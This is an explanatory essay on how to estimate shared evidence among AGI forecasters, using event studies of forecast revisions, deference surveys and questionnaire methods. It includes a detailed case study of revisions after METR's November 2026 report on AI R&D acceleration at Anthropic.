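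The linear model can accommodate such disagreement if the analyst separates the data from the forecaster's view of how the trend will continue and gives that view its own column. Weights can also be negative. For example, a forecaster who thinks rapid growth will use up the available computing power sooner might respond to a higher horizon by giving a later date for AGI. If another forecaster moves earlier on the same news, the column for that shared measurement reduces their covariance, which a count of shared citations would miss.

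The weights remain the weakest part of the method, because few forecasters publish any. The August update gives the weights each author assigned to its three methods, which helps, but each method draws on several sources. For almost everyone else, the analyst has to ask for the weights or guess them from the order and emphasis of the written reasons. In the two-forecaster example, if the analyst knows only that each person's weight on the shared dataset lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the overlap share could be anything from 0.16 to 0.84.

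## Measuring whether forecasters move together after AI news

Written reasons can mislead, because people may choose a date first and justify it afterwards. The timing and size of a forecast change are harder to disguise. If two people learn from the same sources, a new model or evaluation report should move both of their AGI dates at about the same time. Financial economists look for similar reactions in share prices after company announcements, a method called an event study. Applied to forecasts, it needs no resolved question, because it compares each forecast only with the same person's earlier one.

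### Turning forecasts into comparable revisions

The analyst lists each forecaster's successive medians for one fixed event and the date the forecaster settled on each, which can be long before publication. For example, researchers answered the newest AI Impacts survey in December 2024, so their answers can't reflect later events.

The analyst then chooses the news events by a rule before looking at any revisions, because someone who starts from the weeks in which forecasts jumped will always find some AI news nearby. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, would serve as a calendar. The rule "every pre-deployment evaluation and every review of a company's risk report" picks out March 12, May 8, June 26, September 22, October 20 and November 5, 2026. News can still coincide. METR also published its time horizon for Anthropic's Mythos on May 8, so a forecaster who revised the following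 week could have been reacting to either publication.

Revisions also need a common unit. Moving from 2028 to 2027 is a much bigger change of mind than moving from 2060 to 2059, and the natural logarithm of the years remaining reflects this because it treats equal proportional changes as equal. The logarithm also suits news about the pace of AI. If a forecaster thinks AGI is N years away at the old pace, and then learns that progress has become m times as fast, the years remaining fall to N/m and their logarithm falls by ln m, whatever N was. News that the pace has doubled should therefore lower the logarithm by 0.69 for both an optimist and a sceptic.

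The years remaining until both the old and the new median have to be counted from the day of the revision. Otherwise, two forecasters who never change their dates will seem to move together, because their years remaining shrink as time passes.

The analyst then needs to compare event windows with quiet periods, when nothing on the calendar happened, because forecasts drift even then. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving this quarter, and it didn't arrive. That 1% spreads over the later dates, and if about 8% of the forecaster's probability falls in each year around the median, the median moves roughly three weeks later. All careful forecasters drift later in this way, so the analyst subtracts each person's average quiet-period change before correlating the revisions.

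For more than two forecasters, a principal component analysis estimates the share of all movement that one common factor explains. If every pair of n forecasters has the same correlation ρ between revisions, that share is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With five forecasters, it is 60% at ρ = 0.5 and 20% at ρ = 0. Small samples inflate the share, and five unrelated forecasters observed over six events would typically show about half by chance. To see what chance produces in a particular dataset, the analyst can shuffle each person's revisions among the events many times and recalculate the share each time.

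### Two forecasters, one event and one quiet month

Suppose an evaluation report comes out in mid-June 2026 and no event on the calendar falls in July. Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, give their medians at the start of June, July and August.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Median on June 1 | January 2032 | January 2037 |
| Median on July 1 | January 2031 | January 2035 |
| June change in log years remaining | −0.20 | −0.21 |
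| Median on August 1 | February 2031 | December 2034 |
| July change in log years remaining | +0.02 | −0.01 |

On July 1, Ana's old median was 5.5 years away and her new one was 4.5 years away, a log change of ln(4.5/5.5) = −0.20. Ben's went from 10.5 years to 8.5, a log change of −0.21. He moved twice as many years as she did, but their proportional changes were almost equal. The product of their log changes is 0.042 in June and −0.0002 in July, so nearly all of their joint movement happened in June, the month with the event.

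Their uncentred correlation over the two months is 0.99, but this isn't conclusive because one month dominates. Any two people who both moved to earlier dates that month would score close to 1, even if one of them was reacting to something else. With six events, a correlation of 0.5 would still have a standard error of about 0.34. The example also depends on Ana and Ben answering on the same days, which real forecasters seldom do.

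### Forecasts that appear on different days

Suppose Ana and Ben both last published forecasts in December, and a report in February moves each of them by −0.2. Ana next publishes at the end of March and Ben at the end of April, and both publish again at the end of June. In a month-by-month table, Ana's change appears in March and Ben's in April. At least one of the two changes is zero in every month, so all the products are zero and so is the correlation, even though both reacted fully to the same report.

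Irregular dates generally push correlations towards zero in this way, and a finer time grid makes the bias worse. In 1979 the economist Thomas Epps described the same effect in share prices. Widening the grid to half a year would fix Ana and Ben's case, but it would lose most of the information about timing and mix several events together.

Takaki Hayashi and Nakahiro Yoshida proposed an estimator in 2005 that needs no grid. Each revision covers an interval, from the forecaster's previous forecast to the new one. The estimator multiplies each of Ana's revisions by each of Ben's revisions whose interval overlaps hers, and adds up the products. Ana's January–March revision overlaps Ben's January–April revision, which gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Their June revisions are zero, so the total is 0.04. Dividing by the square root of the product of their sums of squared revisions, which is also 0.04,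 gives a correlation of 1.

Intervals that overlap by only a few days also count, and their products are mostly noise. The noise averages out over a long series, but not over three or four revisions. The estimator also assumes that forecasters publish on dates unrelated to the news, but many AGI forecasters don't. Lifland and colleagues wrote that they wanted to publish their November post quickly because the subject was urgent. If forecasters publish mainly after something has sharply changed their views, the record includes their large joint moves but omits the weeks when they disagreed or saw no reason to change. Surveys on a fixed schedule avoid this problem.

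### What joint revisions reveal about overlap

Let A₀ be Ana's forecast at the start of the observation period, Dₐ her total revision, and A₁ = A₀ + Dₐ her forecast at the end. Define B₀, D_b and B₁ = B₀ + D_b the same way for Ben. The outcome is now the log of the years remaining, scaled so that its variance is 1. Published medians suit this version because, for a lognormal distribution, the log of the median equals the expected log.

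A calibrated forecaster cannot predict their own revision. If Ana could tell from what she already knew that she would move earlier, she should have moved already. Her revision is therefore uncorrelated with her first forecast, and her informedness, δ, grows by exactly the variance of the revision. For the two of them,

Cov(A₁, B₁) = Cov(A₀, B₀) + Cov(A₀, D_b) + Cov(Dₐ, B₀) + Cov(Dₐ, D_b).

The overlap share, λ, depends on the left side of the equation, but an event study measures only the last term, the evidence that reached both forecasters during the period. The first term, Cov(A₀, B₀), is the evidence they already shared at the start, and their revisions don't measure it. The two middle terms are positive when one forecaster learns during the period what the other already knew before it.

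Suppose both forecasters have δ = 0.20 at the end, of which 0.05 came from revisions, and their revisions correlate at 0.9. The last term is then 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. If neither was catching up with the other, the covariance of their first forecasts can be anything from 0 to 0.15. A correlation of 0.9 between revisions is therefore compatible with any overlap share from 0.045/0.20 = 0.23 to 0.195/0.20 = 0.98, because these two forecasters learned most of what they know before the first observation.

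An assumption that two forecasters have always shared has no effect on how their forecasts move together. If Ana and Ben both wrongly believe that benchmark tasks resemble real research work, their forecast dates contain the same error before and after every event. Starting the series earlier helps only if it then covers a time before they adopted the assumption.

A forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable, but forecasters who react too slowly tend to keep revising in the same direction. Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts to earlier dates in April 2026 and again in November. Two revisions are too few to show that either reacted too slowly, since two fair coin flips match half the time, but a longer run in the same direction would mean that part of their November revision was overdue.

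### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best-documented case of forecasters moving together followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from using AI in research, and what might stop it.

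The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI. METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, internal surveys and about 15 staff interviews. Two Anthropic researchers collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback throughout. Anthropic withheld a few things METR asked for.

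METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae, Anthropic had reported 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure by including unreleased models.

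METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. The evidence for that share is the hardest to assess. In informal Slack polls, staff using the strongest internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Luisa Rodriguez, in a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the speed-up began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. That timing is consistent with AI being a cause, but METR also thinks other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

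METR listed reasons why the speed-up could turn out smaller or larger than it appears. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But automating more research could speed up progress further. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Chan and Huamani also mention disagreements within METR's team in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

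Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes him as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

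On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers.

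### Who revised, and by how much

Two forecasters gave a date for the same milestone before and after the report. Eli Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had expected a superhuman AI researcher in about 2030 and now expects one in 2027. Kokotajlo had given even odds of one before 2029 and now also says 2027.

On November 10, the middle of 2030 was 3.6 years away and the end of 2027 was 1.1 years away, so Lifland's log change was about −1.2, or −1.7 if his new median is the middle of 2027. Kokotajlo's change was between about −0.6 and −1.2 on the same assumptions. A 1.9-fold speed-up would move someone who had expected the old pace to continue by ln 1.9, or 0.64. Lifland moved by at least about 1.2, nearly twice as much, and he had already expected some speed-up, so the benchmark figure alone cannot account for his revision.

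Their model may explain some of the rest. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone, and they keep only the model runs that match it. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. That date is so early partly because AI in those runs has better research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments, and partly because the runs include further automation. One number from METR therefore changed the forecasters' estimates of both AI's current level and its rate of progress.

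Other forecasters shifted without giving two comparable dates. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Rodriguez reports that he now says he was seriously wrong and calls the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. She also reports that Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, puts the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave three days of talks after the report and, in Mowshowitz's summary, predicts that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. None of these can enter a correlation without an earlier forecast of the same event, though an analyst could still record the direction of Greenblatt's shift.

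Mowshowitz made only minor updates. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, and he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a rapid speed-up for months, and that people who needed METR's confirmation to believe them should have updated earlier. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Opus 5.5.

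If he is right about himself, his case illustrates the middle terms in the formula. Lifland learned in November what Mowshowitz had accepted earlier, so Lifland's revision correlates with Mowshowitz's previous forecast but hardly at all with Mowshowitz's revision. An event study limited to November would treat the two as nearly independent, although they might share most of their evidence. Confirming this would require forecasts that Mowshowitz made in the spring and summer.

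The philosopher Toby Ord disputes the size of the speed-up. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that, after allowing for the jump, Ord reads the published scores as showing progress about 1.4 times as fast. She also mentions that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller compared with other companies' models. METR says this could be because Anthropic was catching up, or because its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

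### One evaluator's judgement behind many forecasts

Shlegeris replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. If Shlegeris is right, Ord's criticism covers a minor part of the case, and nobody outside METR and Anthropic can examine the rest.

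Such a forecast therefore rests on METR's judgement, and a forecaster who adopts the figure also adopts any mistakes METR made in weighing ambiguous evidence. Suppose ten forecasters each cut their expected time to AGI by a factor of 1.9 because of the report, and Ord's 1.4 turns out to be right. All ten forecasts, and their average, are then too short by a factor of 1.9/1.4, or about 1.36, so someone who expects AGI in two years should expect it in 2.7.

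METR's judgement also rests on data from the company it was assessing. A forecaster who treats the report and Anthropic's model documentation as separate confirmations counts many of the same benchmark scores twice. The economist Karthik Tadepalli provided a more useful check. According to Rodriguez, Tadepalli set out to cast doubt on the result with public data and came away convinced. But public data can test only the published comparison, not the 80% that METR attributed to AI.

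Readers can discount METR's judgement by different amounts, which is one source of independent variation in their forecasts. Someone who gives the report half as much weight as another reader will revise their forecast about half as far in log terms. If this ratio stays the same across events, the two readers' revisions correlate perfectly, so a small revision doesn't show that a forecaster has separate evidence.

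ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish promised Anthropic's own analysis of the same speed-up within weeks. An analyst could record everybody's forecasts now, before the analysis comes out. If its figure differs from METR's, the people who adopted METR's number should move towards the new one together.

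### Forecasts that hardly moved, or moved later

Joint movement was much weaker earlier in 2026. When Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their Automated Coder dates forward in April, the log changes were about −0.49 and −0.32 respectively. Lifland moved slightly further in years, but Kokotajlo's proportional change was about 50% larger.

The Metaculus median for the first general AI system moved earlier by 0.11 in log terms between October 2025 and March 2026, then moved back by 0.01 by the end of July. Overall, the community therefore moved in the same direction as the AI Futures Project but much less, and most of its movement may have come before April. Metaculus's forecast for "weakly general AI", a separate question with easier criteria, moved later between November 2025 and July 2026.

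The Metaculus median could have moved later even if its forecasters had the same news as other forecasters. Suppose they had given weakly general AI a 10% chance of arriving in those eight months, and had put about 20% of their probability in each year around the median. If it didn't arrive, that alone would move the median about three months later. This shift is larger for nearer dates, so the same good news about AI could move a distant median earlier while a near one still moved later. The community median is also slow to move partly because some people seldom update their forecasts.

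LEAP's panelists answer on fixed dates whether or not anything has happened, which removes the bias that arises when people publish forecasts because they feel alarmed. Their answers can be used to measure revisions only if the Forecasting Research Institute repeats a question word for word and the analyst compares the same people in both waves. LEAP's programming-benchmark forecasts from late 2025 and its time-horizon forecasts from spring 2026 concern different tests, so the difference between them doesn't show that panelists revised their forecasts.

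METR published the Mythos time horizon three days before the spring wave closed, so the institute could compare the AGI dates forecast by panelists who answered before and after that day. The later group would include only answers from the last few days, and people who answer at the last minute may differ in other ways, so a small gap would mean little.

All of these Metaculus and LEAP figures predate METR's November report. The most informative comparison would be between the Metaculus medians in the weeks before and after November 5, because most Metaculus forecasters have no working connection with METR or the AI Futures Project. If the median moved by anything like 0.6, the report reached forecasters far beyond a small circle in Berkeley. If the median did not move, the revisions described above would look more like the response of one community than of forecasters in general.

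### Separating a common source from copying

Forecasters may move together because they read the same report, because one copied another, because they put different data into similar models, or because the question's wording changed. Each cause produces a different pattern in the order and size of their revisions.

Forecasters who react independently to the same source tend to revise soon after it appears, in no consistent order, and by amounts that depend on what they already knew. A forecaster who copies another revises after the other has published, and towards the other's date. This can happen even in a month with little AI news. An analyst can look for copying by correlating each forecaster's revisions with the other's revisions in the following weeks, to see whether one regularly moves first. Copying can be reasonable, since a forecaster may have good reason to trust the person they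 follow.

METR's report appeared on November 5 and the AI Futures Project's post on November 10. Anyone who published a new date between those two days can't have taken it from the post, although they might have talked to the people who wrote it. Someone who published a new date on November 15 could have taken it from either. The figures people cite may help separate the two sources, but 1.7 is a poor clue because it is both the AI-driven speed-up that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's work and the total speed-up that Anthropic had given for Haiku 5.5.

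The size of the moves is of limited help here. Lifland and Kokotajlo were about a year and a half apart and now both say 2027, which could suggest that one moved towards the other, but two equal and separate reactions could also put both in the same year. If Kokotajlo's new median is the middle of 2027 and Lifland's log change exactly matched his, Lifland's new median would be December 2027. Only the months of the new medians could distinguish the two explanations.

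Similar models can produce joint movement even when the data differ. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several kinds of evidence to a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | What it extrapolates | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent rate of AI progress, without further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
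| Automation levels | Anthropic's graph of how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | How much more each point on the capabilities index now helps research | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | METR's estimate of the speed-up due to AI | February 2027 |

The dates differ by about 16 months, and most of them fall in 2027. But much of the underlying data comes from inside Anthropic, and one team chose how to extend every line. Benjamin Todd's separate estimate that AI would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 uses the same graph as the automation row. To measure how much of the agreement comes from a shared model, the analyst can run the model on old data and see how much of the revision remains. If two forecasters' dates still move together when each receives the other's data, the model is responsible for much of the link.

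Changes in wording usually show up as a jump on one platform on the day of the change. If Metaculus reworded its question on the first general AI system, and its median jumped while the median on Manifold's copy did not, the rewording would be the likely cause. A forecaster can also change the wording by switching milestones. Lifland's April date of mid-2030 was for the Automated Coder, but his date of about 2030 before the November report was for the superhuman AI researcher, which should be harder to build. He had therefore probably moved his forecast earlier between April and November, and an analyst who compared only his April and November dates would attribute that movement to METR's report.

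The best protection against all of these confusions is for forecasters to state beforehand what would change their forecasts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published before METR's report, does this in its title, where the author says they would then radically shorten their timelines. The author thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having all of Anthropic's technical staff work four times as fast. If the author later changes that view and moves their forecast date, the reason for the revision will already be on record. If the size of the planned revision were also recorded, an analyst could compare it with the actual one and attribute any extra movement to other causes.

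## Asking forecasters what they relied on

Revisions show what forecasters learned while someone was recording their predicted dates, but most AGI forecasters learned much of what they know before that. The simplest way to find out about the earlier evidence is to ask them. Few researchers have tried this, and people don't always know where their views came from.

### Sam Clarke's survey of October 2022

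In October 2022 Sam Clarke, of the research organisation GovAI, published *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He suspected that few people who quoted an AGI date had worked it out themselves. If so, they were treating one another's dates as independent when all the dates came from "the same (e.g.) ten people", and were more confident than their evidence justified. Clarke advised people to say whom they deferred to whenever they gave a date, and linked to a short survey.

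Clarke's survey was open to anyone, and 91 people responded. It asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Each was given at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, each with about twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third hardly changed the results.

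Several of these forecasters had reached their dates together. McCaffary's *AI timelines deference* grouped those who had written the same report or had repeatedly expressed similar views in public. One group contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing power that advanced AI would need by comparing it with biological systems. Another contained Yudkowsky and MIRI. Kokotajlo was in a group by himself.

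Clarke acknowledged that the respondents had selected themselves and probably didn't represent the forum's users, let alone everyone who discusses AGI dates. The survey recorded how people ranked their sources but not how much weight they gave each one. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how closely they must examine an argument before its conclusion counts as their own view, and they probably used different standards.

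Nobody appears to have repeated the survey, so it describes one community shortly before ChatGPT came out. A repeat today would probably find more people naming the AI Futures Project and METR, but that is a guess.

### From names to correlations

The linear source model can treat a person as a source, just as it can a chart. Suppose two forecasters each give half their weight to Cotra's date and half to a private signal, and the three signals are independent with variance 1. The covariance of the two forecasts is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each forecast has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so their correlation is 0.5. As with written sources, this correlation equals the overlap share, λ, only if both forecasters are calibrated and equally informed.

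Forecasters can also defer to someone indirectly. If the second forecaster has never read Cotra but gives half their weight to a friend who gives half of theirs to Cotra, a quarter of the second forecast comes from Cotra. The correlation between the two forecasts is then 0.29, although the two forecasters would name different people in a survey. One commenter on Clarke's results suspected that some of the people named less often were deferring to people in the other clusters.

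Forecasters can also defer to each other. If two people with independent evidence each give half their weight to the other's current date, and keep adjusting until neither moves, each ends up with two thirds of the weight on their own evidence and one third on the other's. Their forecasts then correlate at 0.8, even though they have no common source to name.

An analyst can use the names respondents give to estimate the average correlation within a group. In an invented example, 30% of respondents give half their weight to Cotra, 10% each give half to Karnofsky, Christiano and Yudkowsky, and 40% use only their own evidence. Two people picked at random have the same source with probability 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12, so the average correlation is 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06. Counting Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano as one source raises the probability to 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26 and the average correlation to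 0.13. The true figure for this group lies between the two, because the three share some evidence but each also has their own.

### When one person influences everyone

Fernandes (2026), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, asks what happens to an average when experts see some of one another's forecasts before they report their own. In his model, n experts begin with forecasts that have an error variance of σ² and a common error correlation of ρ. Each looks once at the forecasts of their contacts and reports the average of those and their own. A decision-maker who doesn't know who spoke to whom then averages the reports, and the variance of the result is

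σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)Q].

Without any conversation, Q would be 1/n, as in the ordinary formula for an average. With conversation, Q depends on who talks to whom.

Suppose nine of ten experts talk only to the tenth. Each of the nine reports a date halfway between their own and the tenth expert's, and the tenth reports the average of all ten original dates. In the average of these reports, the tenth expert's original forecast has a weight of 0.46 and each of the others has a weight of 0.06. Q is the sum of the squared weights, 0.46² + 9 × 0.06² = 0.244. If the original errors were independent, the ten would do as well as about four independent forecasters. Adding people to such a network soon stops helping, and beyond 15 experts the variance rises.

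Conversation does no harm in this model when everyone has the same number of contacts. If all ten people see all ten forecasts, they all report the average, which the decision-maker would have calculated anyway. Their errors now correlate perfectly, but each person has become more accurate. An analyst who combined the new correlation of 1 with the size of the errors before the conversation would wrongly conclude that nine of the ten people had contributed nothing.

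The loss is also small when the original errors are highly correlated. With ten experts around one central person, the variance is 41% higher than without conversation at ρ = 0.2, but only 3.5% higher at ρ = 0.8. AGI forecasters may well be closer to ρ = 0.8, because much of what will decide the date is unknown to all of them. In that case, a network like the one in Clarke's survey wouldn't make a plain average much less accurate.

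Fernandes assumes that all the experts start out equally accurate, but people may defer to Cotra because she has thought about the question more than they have. With independent errors, a weight of 0.46 on the central person would be ideal if everyone else's typical error were about 2.8 times as large as that person's. It is unknown whether anyone has that large an advantage in forecasting AGI.

### A questionnaire

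An analyst who wants more than three names could ask each forecaster the following questions about one precisely defined event.

| Question | Use in the estimate |
|---|---|
| What was your median before you discussed it or looked at other forecasts? | Shows how alike the forecasts were before discussion |
| What is your median now? | Shows how far discussion moved it |
| Divide 100 points among the data, arguments and people behind your current median. | Fills the forecaster's row in the table of sources |
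| Whom did you consult, and what did they rely on? | Traces each person back to their evidence |
| What would your median be without METR's data? | Checks the points |
| What do you think the average answer of this panel will be? | Gives a separate estimate of the evidence everyone has |

Forecasters should give their forecast before they are asked what they relied on, because a question that mentions METR may remind them of its chart and change their median. They should also give it before any discussion, because few people can accurately recall what they thought before they heard other opinions.

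Research on company earnings forecasts supports collecting the first forecast early. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2020) tracked how much public information users of the forecasting site Estimize viewed before forecasting. They then worked with the site to restrict what randomly chosen users could see, and found that independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus. The paper reports that Estimize switched to a "blind" platform in November 2015. Logs of what people looked at are better evidence than their memories, and a forecasting website could collect similar logs for AGI questions.

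As an example of how the answers combine, suppose two forecasters, Clara and Dan, both consulted Eve. Clara gives 40 points to METR's data, 30 to Eve and 30 to private evidence. Dan gives 20 to METR's data, 30 to Eve and 50 to private evidence. Eve says half of her forecast came from METR.

If the analyst ignores Eve, METR's data are the only source Clara and Dan share, and their forecasts correlate at 0.22. Counting Eve as a separate shared source raises the correlation to 0.47. If the analyst also traces Eve's forecast back to its sources, METR's share becomes 0.55 for Clara and 0.35 for Dan, and the correlation rises to 0.53. All three correlations assume that the sources are independent and have equal variance.

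The two medians provide a check on the points. Suppose Dan's median was 2040 before he spoke to Eve and 2036 afterwards, and Eve's was 2032. He moved halfway towards her date, which suggests a weight of 0.5, not the 0.3 he reported. The difference may mean that Eve also told him about evidence he then counted as his own.

Some forecasters already keep separate estimates from before and after deferring to others. One who gives even odds that AI will fully automate AI research within five years wrote in a forum comment that they usually state probabilities close to their view before deference, to avoid deference cascades. Taking other people's views into account would make their median somewhat later. They added that it's hard to separate the two views completely, because their own comes from talking to many people.

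### Questions about missing evidence

When sources repeat one another, asking forecasters what their median would be without each source can understate how much they rely on the sources together. Suppose a forecaster's median is 2033. They say it would be 2034 without METR's data, 2034 without company revenue, and 2041 without either. The two separate shifts add up to two years, but removing both sources shifts the median by eight, because each source hardly matters while the forecaster still has the other. The questionnaire therefore also needs to ask about groups of sources, such as METR's data together with every forecast that uses them.

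The answer also depends on when someone asks. In 2025 a reader asked the makers of *AI 2027* about METR's graph, and one of them replied that it hadn't influenced their dates because they had formed their views and written most of the scenario before METR published it. By the spring of 2026, three of the four main reasons Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for revising their forecasts were METR data. The 2025 answer may have been accurate, but an analyst who applied it to the later forecasts would badly underestimate how much evidence they shared with those of other people who used the graph.

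Forecasters may also find it hard to imagine not knowing something. People who have believed in rapid progress for a year will find other reasons for it, and may honestly say that their date would be the same without the chart that convinced them. Asking about future evidence avoids this problem. For example, a survey could ask forecasters what their median date would become if METR's next report gave a doubling time of eight months instead of four.

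### Predicting what others will say

Forecasters may reveal shared evidence indirectly when they predict one another's answers. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each person for their own best judgement and an estimate of everyone else's average judgement. Together, the two answers make it possible to separate evidence everybody has from evidence only some people have.

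Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, sets out the model. Everyone knows the shared information, which on its own would give the estimate s. Each person also has a private signal t, to which they give a weight of w, so their forecast is f = (1 − w)s + wt. They don't know the other people's private signals, so their best guess is that these will average f, their own estimate of the truth. Their prediction of the others' average is therefore

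g = (1 − w)s + wf.

Across the group, the predictions g rise by w years for each one-year increase in the forecasts f. A slope w near 0 means nearly all the weight is on shared information, and a slope near 1 means nearly all of it is on private signals.

For example, a forecaster who says 2030 predicts that the others will average 2036, and one who says 2042 predicts 2039. Their predictions differ by 3 years and their forecasts by 12, so w = 3/12 = 0.25. Each puts three quarters of the weight on shared information, which alone would imply a forecast of 2038. A real estimate would need many more than two people.

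This shared weight of 0.75 differs from the overlap share λ in two ways. It includes the baseline, whereas λ measures only evidence beyond the baseline. It also excludes the agreement between separate private signals that arises to some extent because they are about the same outcome, which λ includes. If the baseline is worth one unit of evidence, a public report two units and each private signal one unit, w is again 0.25, but λ is 0.92. If the analyst counts the public report as part of the baseline, λ is only 0.25. The slope is therefore useful for estimating λ only after the analyst has chosen a baseline.

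The slope is also ambiguous when only some forecasters have private evidence. If a proportion p of the group does, the slope is p × w, so a slope of 0.25 could mean that everyone has a little private evidence or that half the group has twice as much.

The method has improved averages where researchers could check the answers. A plain average of forecasts gives too much weight to shared information because each person's forecast includes it. Pivoting corrects this by moving the average away from what people predicted others would say. Rilling moves it by twice the difference between the average forecast and the average prediction of others' forecasts. In his tests on 12 datasets about calories, grocery prices, biased coins, basketball and general knowledge, this beat the plain average on all 12, and the difference was statistically significant on 10.

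The coin experiments are the most relevant, because the experimenters decided who saw which flips. When everyone had private flips, Rilling's correction reduced the typical error by 30%. When the better-informed people had all seen the same extra flips, it reduced the error by only 8%. AGI forecasters may be in a similar position, since people close to METR or to an AI company may all know the same unpublished facts. Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* gives a separate correction for each of three ways a group can share information, but an analyst would first have to know which one applies.

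Forecasters can look up what others have said about AGI dates. If the question is about "other forecasters", everyone may give the Metaculus median, and the slope will be 0 whatever they know. The question should therefore be about a named panel that hasn't yet published its answers.

People also tend to overestimate how much others agree with them. This raises the slope, so the group seems to share less evidence than it does. The opposite error is also possible. A forecaster who says 2030 may know that the rest of the panel will say 2050 because they think the benchmarks mean less, not because they lack evidence. The model treats any difference between forecasters as a difference in private signals, so it cannot represent this disagreement.

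### The dispute over LEAP's question

In the first wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute gave panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's report misdescribed this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress, and readers of the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the error in November 2025.

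The share of panelists an expert expects to choose "rapid" can differ from the expert's own probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30%. The institute scored answers by squared error, which makes 30% the best answer. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median, 10%. An expert who misread the question and gave their own probability would say 25%. Some respondents probably made this mistake, since one superforecaster admitted to it and the institute's staff had described the question inconsistently.

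Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger of the institute defended the design on the grounds that nobody can objectively score a belief about whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can score a prediction of what a panel will say and reward accuracy. Karger also argued that the question remains useful even with a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens, because that person can still predict what their colleagues will say. The critics answered that you can't tell from one number what a panelist believes about AI and what they believe about the panel. A panelist who is unsure about progress and one who thinks the panel will answer at random could both say 50%.

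The institute corrected the wording of its report. Karger said the main findings didn't depend on this one question out of 18, and the critic who had analysed the error agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest. But the answers can't be corrected, because nobody knows which question each person was answering.

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute changed how it asked about AGI. Respondents gave the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This avoids the confusion between shares and chances, but the answers still mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel.

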